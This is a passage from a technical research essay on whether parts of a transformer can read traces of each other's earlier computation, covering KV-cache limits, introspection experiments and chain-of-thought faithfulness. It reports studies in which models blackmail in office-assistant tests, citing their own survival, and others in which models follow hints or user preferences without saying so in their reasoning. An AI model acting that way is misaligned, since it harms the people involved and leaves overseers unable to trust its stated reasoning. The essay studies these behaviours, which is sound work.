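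Each hop uses up a layer, so components higher in the stack have a shorter reach. Suppose the Brake is in layer 20 of that model and gives way at token 3,000. The 12 layers above it can carry the trace at most 6,132 tokens, just enough to reach token 9,000. If the Brake were in layer 21, the trace could get no further than token 8,621. Some models avoid this limit by including layers without a window. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, follows every three windowed layers with one that attends to all earlier tokens.

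DeLise and Cromelin tested how much earlier information survives in practice. They gave five open models a text that stated a secret code, followed it with filler, and asked for the code at the end, scoring the models on a choice of four answers. The software kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache. In the control condition, the models read the last 512 tokens from scratch, and once the code was outside those tokens, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

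With the rolling cache, accuracy varied widely by model. As soon as the code's own entry was out of reach, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer. In a harder version, an early instruction specified which marker would come before the code, and the code appeared 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window. When the instruction and the code were less than a window apart, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When they were at least a window apart, the averages fell to 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models were close to chance.

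In these cases the cache held information that the remaining text did not. The two best of the five models are also the only two whose designs include sliding windows. They may have learned to pass information along as a result, though the five models differ in many other ways. The information that survived was a word from the text, and the study didn't test whether a trace of what a component had done would last as long.

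Results from small models trained to generate video-game rooms are less encouraging. In *Context Compaction for World Models*, Tirmazi (2026) found that when these models had to continue from rooms they had generated themselves, the ones with sliding windows in their lower layers lost nearly all their ability to reproduce an earlier room. The finding may be relevant to language models because they also continue from their own output during a rollout, but a model with 14 million parameters may be a poor guide to one thousands of times larger.

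Compressing the KV cache removes only part of the record that earlier computation leaves for later components. Some methods store each number less precisely, some discard directions in which the vectors vary little, and some evict positions that have received little attention. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* describes a method that allocates no storage to the directions that matter least to attention, and it reports near-lossless results, measured by accuracy on standard benchmarks. If a faint trace of which component yielded to another had no effect on those scores, a method like this could delete it and still count as near-lossless.

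Context compaction removes the most. When a session outgrows the context window, the software that runs an agent such as Claude Code typically has a model summarise the session so far, then continues from the summary. None of the old cache carries over, so compaction in effect ends one rollout and begins another, connected only by tokens. Tirmazi describes a newer arrangement in which OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. The search returns old messages and tool outputs, but the model has to compute new keys and values for them in a different context.

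### Designs that change who can read whom

The one-way rule follows from where a standard transformer gets its keys and values, and some recent designs get them elsewhere. According to Tirmazi, the upper layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash compute all their keys and values from the middle layer's output. The upper layers' own work therefore never enters the cache, and not even higher layers can read it at later tokens. A late component like the Checker would affect later tokens only through the text.

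In *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026), each layer instead computes its stored keys and values from its own output. This lets a component read what it wrote earlier, but lower layers still can't use what higher layers computed. At 300 million parameters, a six-layer version predicted text better than an ordinary 24-layer transformer (a loss of 2.860 against 2.892). *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) also carries a state from position to position at every layer.

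Huang and colleagues' Latent Recurrent Transformer lets information pass from late layers to earlier ones. It takes the residual stream from a high layer at the previous token and feeds it into the layers at the current token, through both the residual stream and the keys and values. Those keys and values are cached, so the information doesn't have to be relayed through thousands of later tokens. An early layer at token 9,000 could attend directly to the cache entry for token 3,001 and read what a late layer had computed at token 3,000.

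In the four-layer example, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Open pairings out of 16 | Can a component read its own earlier output? | Can higher layers' work reach lower ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 6 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's approach, with two lower and two upper layers | 5 | No | No |
| Recurrent Transformer | 10 | Yes | No |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer, feeding back layer 4 | 16 | Yes | Yes |

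Feedback of this kind makes training harder because the tokens of a text must be processed one at a time, whereas a standard transformer can train on all of them at once. Huang and colleagues avoid this sequential processing with an approximation that uses about twice as much computation per token. At 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, their models still outperformed ordinary transformers given the same total computation, and they generated text with only 9% more delay.

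A feedback loop may already be in wide use. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but said the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the architecture as a rumour.

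In a looped model that keeps separate cache entries for each pass, a layer on its second pass can read what every layer did on the first pass at earlier tokens. The Checker's first-pass computation could then affect the Brake without any sign of this in the text. But with just two passes, the Checker's second-pass computation can reach the Brake only through a token, which limits further interaction between them.

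## Do models in fact consult their own earlier internal states?

A later step can attend to vectors that lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but a trained model may use them only to look up which words appeared. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether the model uses them for more than that, because in an ordinary rollout the text determines the cached vectors. A model that seems to remember what it was doing at an earlier token may have worked it out again from the words. To test whether it uses its earlier internal states, researchers keep the text the same and change those states.

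### How far rereading can take a model

Some AI services let a user write the start of a model's reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues as if the words were its own. A model that disowns a prefill could be comparing it with a stored trace of what it had been about to write, but it might also be reacting to words that look unlike its own.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models say that planted text isn't theirs. They wrote everyday questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way across all seven rephrasings. Then they planted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they were placed,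 and never flagged its own writing. The most effective prompting raised the detection rate to 95% for text planted in its reasoning.

Much of this ability seems to rest on surface cues. Anthropic's models flagged planted reasoning far more often when a different model had reworded it, and less often when it imitated the target model's own replies. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in one set of coding transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

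Measuring internal activity doesn't remove the problem by itself. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had derived from the model's own hidden states. This looked like self-monitoring, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better. When they derived labels that no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label.

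### A planted word and a planted intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, used a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's residual stream just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding that vector to the residual stream at another point pushes the model's internal state toward bread without changing any text.

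In the test, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation with the vector for that word injected at the tokens of the sentence, before the planted reply. The model now called the word an accident significantly less often. In the examples Lindsey shows, it accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

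Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and compared the matching concept with several controls. Injecting the concept for some other word had a smaller effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Injecting the right concept after the planted word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, didn't produce a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked whether the injection had simply overwritten the sentence. In a companion test with the same layout, every Claude model did well above chance at both naming the injected concept and copying the sentence correctly.

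Because the words are identical in every condition, the model's answer must depend on vectors computed at earlier tokens. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word that appeared with the word the earlier activity had predicted, but the experiment didn't identify any such heads.

It is less clear what the injected vector represents. It may act as an intention to say "bread", or it may make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looks reasonable when the model works out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey treats these as two ends of a spectrum. Both involve reading earlier states, but only the first involves a record of what the model was about to do.

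The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but many others showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer slightly past the middle. Lindsey's other tests worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way up, where this effect was absent. This suggests that models use several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect earlier states.

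### Injecting into the cache alone

Lindsey's best-known test is less informative about memory. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injection continued while the model was answering, so the model didn't have to consult any earlier internal state.

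Pearson-Vogel and colleagues closed this gap using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the software built the cache for a fixed first exchange. They then switched off the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The text of the conversation was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

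At first, the probability of "yes" was almost the same without an injection (0.2%) as with one (0.3%). Then the researchers added to the first message a document containing Janus's argument about paths through the cache and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Some of this could be a general drift toward "yes". Injection shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. The shift on the question about injected thoughts was 39.1 points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. Across 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for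 the concept vectors.

Much of what the model's layers contain does not appear in its final answer. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. A difference between the injected and clean runs appeared at about layer 48. In the injected runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then the last two or three layers sharply reduced it.

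They also tested whether the signal showed which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the right number. Mutual information measures how much one can learn about the true concept from the answers, from 0 bits for guessing to 3.17 bits for perfect identification. For answers read at layer 62, it was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With the document, the model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6%, though it also often chose these two when another concept was correct. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

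Getting the model to use this information in its answer depends on the prompt in ways that are hard to predict. When the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document at all, and the highest figure, 84%, came from adding meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The document's effect also varied by model. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection, so that 50% is chance:

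| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered "yes" 97% of the time when there had been no injection. Its accuracy implies that it answered "yes" only about 73% of the time when there had been one. The same explanation helped both Qwen models but made Llama less accurate than chance.

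### Swapping the cache under a finished answer

Injected vectors come from outside a model, but Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used material that the model had produced itself. Their model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seems to choose a topic before it begins to write. When they gave it open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" 50 times each, its responses covered a much narrower range of topics than those of the base model, the version before its training as an assistant.

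Asvin G. and Lindsey paired eight open requests with specific ones of the same length, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They told the model that half the time, researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the question and then judge whether they had done so. Before the model gave its verdict, they replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the paired request.

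The researchers did this in two directions. In the first, the model had answered the open request freely, and they patched in the entries for the haggis request. The model then wrongly said its own answer was prefilled. This happened in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the patch. In the second, the researchers had prefilled an answer about haggis after the open request, and the model correctly flagged it with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Patching in the entries for the haggis request lowered that probability in all five areas they tested, to below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth.

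The patch still flipped the verdict when the researchers applied it after the model had finished its answer, just as it began its analysis. By then the model had computed and cached every vector in the answer using the original entries. If it had compared its answer with its plan while writing and stored the result on the answer's tokens, that result would have survived the patch and the verdict would have stayed the same. The model must therefore have made the comparison during its analysis, by going back to the user's tokens. Llama seems to store the information needed for a comparison, but not a finished judgement that later steps could look up.

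Models do store finished conclusions in other settings. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) uses "prefill" differently, to mean the stage when a model first processes its prompt. It studied decisions that depend on one field in the prompt. The cached entries for the field itself drove less than 1% of the decision. Nearly all of the effect came from the entries for later tokens, where the model had already stored a conclusion drawn from the field. This is good evidence that later steps use earlier computation and don't just look up the words. But those conclusions are about the prompt, and the finding doesn't extend to what the model itself did.

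A weakness of the patching experiment as a test of stored intentions is that the entries from the haggis request carry the request itself, including the word "haggis", as well as a plan to write about it. After the patch, an answer about pizza would follow a request about haggis, and the model could call the answer prefilled because it didn't fit the request. Swapping entries between two ordinary runs can't avoid this, because identical requests produce identical entries. Lindsey's injection test doesn't have this problem, since it leaves the words in place.

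### A response to surprise that needs no question

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models are less uncertain about the next token when reading their own text, even when no one asks about prefills. They measured this uncertainty as entropy. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads its own replies, its median entropy is 0.02 nats, which is close to certainty, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Some of that gap exists because the replies are easier text, so the researchers had five models each read answers to the same 20 questions from all five. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

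Part of the explanation is that the model reacts to surprise. Suppose its entropy before a token arrives is *H*. The surprise of the token, *S*, is −ln of the probability that the model had given it, so a token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats. On average, *S* equals *H*. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended more and less likely tokens to a fixed text and found that the entropy of the next prediction, *H*′, roughly followed

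(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. The sensitivity *a* was similar for the base model and the assistant. On web text, *β* was near zero for both. In a chat, *β* was strongly negative for the assistant, so the assistant grew more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

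The researchers found directions in the residual stream that track how surprising the latest token was, and pushing the stream along them raised or lowered the entropy of the output. These directions were already detectable at layer 21 of 80. The previous token's finished prediction forms only at the top of the network, so it isn't available to layer 21. The surprise signal there must come from an early version of that prediction or from a fresh estimate.

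The explicit verdict about prefills doesn't use this signal. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of their cache patch into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole flip. So Llama has a running response to surprise that affects its confidence all the time, and it makes a separate comparison with its earlier plans when it has to give a verdict.

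### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models may detect only that something unusual happened, which would be of little use as a record of past conduct. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Its wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, and 74.8% of them were "apple".

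Lederman and Mahowald also found a difference between the two abilities when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, so detection didn't depend on the injection continuing. But it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Right answers also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. They suggest that the model first detects an anomaly and identifies the concept afterwards, because the continuing injection pushes it toward related words.

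Lederman and Mahowald apply this to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result. They argue that the cache retains information about which concept the researchers injected, but that this doesn't show that whatever detects the injection can use that information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. They add that a signal carrying no information about the concept wouldn't let the model pick the right number from a shuffled list, so some later computation must be using that information. Their own data support distinguishing between detecting an injection and identifying the concept, since mutual information was highest under prompts where yes-or-no detection was at chance.

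Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how detection works in the 62-layer Gemma3-27B. After an injection at layer 37, very many features in the next few layers each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller set of "gate" features higher up, which otherwise push the model to answer "no". When the researchers reset the top-ranked gate features in injected runs to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

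This circuit is a poor candidate for memory. The injection was still active at the token where the model formed its answer, and disabling any one attention layer after the injection made little difference. The feed-forward block in layer 45 mattered most, and a feed-forward block processes only its own position. The circuit could therefore detect that the current state is odd without retrieving anything from earlier tokens. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the circuit a plausible counterpart to the suppression they saw in the last layers, but they haven't tested whether the same features are responsible.

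Macar and colleagues also found that training can hide the ability. When they removed the direction in the residual stream that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, detection without false alarms was absent after the model was trained to imitate good answers, and first appeared after later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

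### Replications and failures

Later studies have reproduced the gap between detecting and naming. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B detected and named an injected concept in 34.7% of trials, with three false alarms in 972. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random vectors, but named the concept only 3.3% of the time.

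*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extended injection to models that carry a compact running state from token to token. With the injection active during the question, Mamba-3 named 49 of 101 concepts and Nemotron named 93 of 99. In both cases the researchers had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, so the results measure only whether it could name the concept, not whether it could detect the injection.

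The largest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them, either immediately or after they had finished a task, whether anything had changed. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the models' answers separated real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

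A simple probe of the same activity still detected the change in two of the models, with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%. A model trained specifically for the task got all 200 of its test trials right. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but with lower confidence after a real change. This resembles Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that a signal can be strong inside a model and almost absent from its answers. The models Ferrara tested are smaller than nearly all of those that have succeeded, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

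Singh and colleagues question what the successes mean. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, without an injection. Four open models often called this an injection, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. The models' reports seem to depend on whether something is unusual, whatever its source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that unusual text also changes a model's internal states, so a model might have access to those states and still be confused about what changed them.

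Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, and that no existing experiment shows this. A history in the game theorist's sense requires only that later behavior depend on a trace of earlier behavior, and a circuit could respond to such a trace without representing it as anything. The confusion about sources matters more, because a player who can't distinguish the other player's actions from other events can't tell what to reciprocate.

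### From the whole model to its parts

Most of these effects appear only when a prompt asks for them. When Lindsey replaced the explanation about injected thoughts with the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only two of Opus 4.1's 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation containing planted replies, the models almost never remarked on them, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. The response to surprise is an exception, but it depends on how predictable the text is, so it might not register a concession by one component, which could leave the text just as predictable as before.

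The experiments also test the model as a whole. Lindsey added vectors to the whole residual stream, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced every cached entry at the user's tokens. None of these changes corresponds to one component having acted differently. They all measured the model's answer, to which all its components contribute. Ferrara altered individual attention heads in some trials, but the models couldn't report those changes either.

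In the dispute over checking, the best of this evidence would suggest that a model at token 9,000 can consult a trace of what it had been about to do at token 3,000, if something prompts it to. Even that is an extrapolation, because these experiments used short conversations, not thousands of tokens of reasoning. The evidence doesn't show that the Checker can detect what the Brake did.

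## Do later steps act on what the written chain of thought says?

Researchers test whether a model acts on its own text, and not just on its internal states, by changing the text and observing what the model does next.

The chain of thought is the best candidate for a public record inside a rollout, because the Brake and the Checker can both read its tokens at every later step. A single token carries very little information, but a short sentence can express "I'll skip the check". The chain of thought works as a record only if the model writes down the relevant part of what happened and later steps act on it.

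### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue the chain 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write a different sentence in its place. They excluded runs where the replacement meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers from the two sets.

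Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answers more than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first leads toward 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model plans to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of answering 19 jumps. The later calculations affect the answer less because they mostly follow from the plan.

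In a second test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the same problem, the model writes in sentence 12 that it will recheck its first answer. Blocking that sentence markedly changed the predictions in sentence 43, where the model writes that its two answers conflict, and in sentence 66, where it gives the reason the first was wrong. A written decision to check can therefore influence what the model writes more than 50 sentences later.

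### When a model overrules its own text

Models don't always follow what they find in their chain of thought. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a correct chain, deleted everything after it, and made the model carry on from there. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error to a wrong answer:

| Task | Accuracy without the error | Error carried through |
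|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder a task was for the model, the more the model depended on the written step. The kind of error made little difference. Wrong numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic from the hardest set. A model trained specifically for reasoning carried fewer errors through.

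In the other cases the model recovered, sometimes by openly correcting the error and sometimes by continuing as if it weren't there. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably tell these apart. Silent recoveries made up from 4% to 89% of the total, depending on the instructions they gave to the model that judged the continuations.

Models recover so easily partly because their chains of thought are repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, because the model could reach the right answer from the other steps. The model may also have already settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found that models often move from short-lived guesses to a firm answer in one step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the later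 steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

Tests that plant errors in the chain of thought can also mislead. If a chain ends with "The answer is 12", the model can copy the number, so damage near the end may affect the model's answer only because the number is written there. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests for this by deleting the final sentence, or by changing only the final number and leaving the correct steps intact.

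Planted text may also have too little effect because it doesn't sound like the model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models acting as office assistants often resort to blackmail. They added sentences to the reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten or taken from other chains. The researchers got the rest by having the model continue from the same point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. Sentences from the first two sources hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Handwritten sentences also left the next few lines of reasoning unaffected in 24.5% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own.

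The results on math problems may understate how much later steps would rely on a written record of past conduct. A model can ignore a wrong sum because it can redo the sum from the question, but it can't work out from the question whether the Checker gave way at token 3,000. If the text recorded this, later steps would have fewer ways to do without the text, though none of these studies tested such a record.

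### An influence that only the words could carry

Most of these experiments don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the vectors that the model computes from them. Replacing a sentence also changes its vectors, and blocking attention to a sentence removes both. Bogdan and colleagues also found that the heads that focus most on a few important sentences are more common in the later layers, where the vectors they read already contain the results of computation in many lower layers.

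Another experiment in *Thought Branches* comes closer to isolating the effect of the written words. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, added the opening sentences of that chain, and had the model finish the chain 100 times.

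The software computed new keys and values from a prompt without the hint, so the hint could no longer reach the model through the cache. The transplanted sentences still made the model more likely to give the hinted answer, and the effect usually grew gradually as the researchers transplanted more of them. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step, and those choices were enough to make the hinted answer more likely.

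So text alone can carry the influence of something that happened earlier in the computation, but in these chains it didn't identify the source. A reader would find a series of slightly slanted arguments for B, with no mention of the professor.

### What the text leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues measured this kind of omission by planting biases in prompts. Models followed the biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

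Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found higher rates of acknowledgment, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged a hint least often, in 35.5% of cases, when it was presented as an answer they had given earlier. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a model's text as a record of its past conduct. The rates are also rough, as Young notes that three ways of classifying the same chains gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

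A chain of thought can also mention an influence without recording a decision to act on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions along with evidence of the user's leanings, for example on politics. The models sided with the user in 43% to 58% of answers, depending on how they received the evidence. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

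Every model recorded that decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. The share of all cases in which a model silently followed the preference was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

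It isn't clear how far these results extend to the most advanced closed models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation may leave out some causes and still be fair, but a component that relies on the text as a record can't respond to a cause the text omits.

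When the text does give a reason, that reason may have had little effect on the outcome. In the blackmail scenarios, models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues resampled the chains until no sentence with that meaning remained, which took only one to four attempts, and the models' final choices hardly changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove, because the models tended to write them again later, and removing them had a larger effect.

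Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, estimated how much of a model's use of its earlier steps the written logic explains. They first had a capable language model identify which earlier steps each step needed. They then compared the studied model's predictions when it could see its whole chain of thought with its predictions when it could see only the steps identified as necessary. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 18% to 26% of its dependence on earlier steps, depending on the task, went beyond what the logic required. For the final answer alone, the figure was only 3% to 5%.

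If a component responded to another's past conduct, and not just to the state of the problem, the effect would probably be part of that unexplained share. The same share would also include the effects of phrasing habits, repetition, and any mistakes in the map, so the figure allows for some dependence on conduct without being evidence of it.

### Several voices in one chain

Some chains of thought read like an argument between people, in which one voice proposes a step, another objects, and a third suggests a compromise. If each voice belonged to a different component, the text would show which steps each component had promoted or opposed.

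*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* is the most detailed study of such chains. The researchers collected chains for 8,262 problems and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for questions and answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts and reconciliations. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced far more of these than ordinary chat models. Gemini also split each chain into the voices it detected. In the chain for one chemistry problem, it found five, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

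To test Gemini's judgement, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can tell human speakers apart, but a chain of thought has no list of speakers to check its answers against.

The debating style seems to help. In a smaller model, the researchers found an internal feature active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four kinds of conversational behaviour became more common. A 3-billion-parameter model questioned and contradicted itself more during training that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. After 40 steps of this training, the model reached 38% accuracy if the researchers had first trained it on written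 dialogues, and 28% if they had first trained it on monologues.

None of this requires a separate component for each voice. Strengthening a single feature brought out the whole range of conversational behaviour, as one would expect if the model had learned to write debates because debates lead to better answers. The study leaves open whether the chains are discussions among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

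Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for eight roles in a model's internal activity, including a planner, a solver, a verifier and an "arbiter" that commits to an answer. For each role, they prompted the model to adopt it and to avoid it, and took the difference in average internal activity between the two conditions as the role's direction. They then had another model label each paragraph of a chain with a role and checked whether that role's direction was the most active.

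The match was weak. Random rankings score 0.34 on a scale where 1 means the labelled role always ranked first. The four models scored 0.35, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.54, and two of them did worse than a fixed ranking of the roles by frequency. Tracking the eight roles was also not clearly better than tracking random directions for predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The role directions overlapped a good deal, and the solver and verifier directions were among the closest. Herrmann and colleagues stress that their term "polylogue" doesn't imply that a model contains separate agents or voices.

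One of their examples does resemble the Brake. When they pushed a model toward the arbiter direction in the fourth paragraph, it committed to a solution and stopped reasoning. But many heads and feed-forward blocks can write along the same direction in the residual stream, so even a perfect match between a voice and a direction wouldn't identify which components were responsible.

### A skipped check

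Suppose that at token 3,000 the model writes "x = 4, so on to part two" without checking. At token 9,000, every layer can attend to those words and to the text after them, which contains no check. The resampling results suggest that this can matter, since written decisions about whether to recheck are among the sentences that most affect what follows.

But the same words could appear whether the Checker dropped its objection, was overruled, or never objected because the answer looked safe. Something in the prompt might also have made the model less likely to check. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint, including those that never mentioned the hint.

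A fuller sentence, such as "I'll skip the check to save space", wouldn't settle the matter, because the blackmail scenarios show that a stated motive can have almost nothing to do with the decision. The model could even write a quarrel in which one voice demands a check and another persuades it to drop the demand, without either voice belonging to the Checker or the Brake.

The text could still carry information beyond its plain meaning. If the model tended to write "moving on" after the Checker had given way and "clearly" when the Checker had found no problem, later layers could learn to tell the two cases apart. This signal would be noisy because many other components also affect word choice. None of these experiments tested for it.

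## Can one component tell what another did, and make its answer felt?

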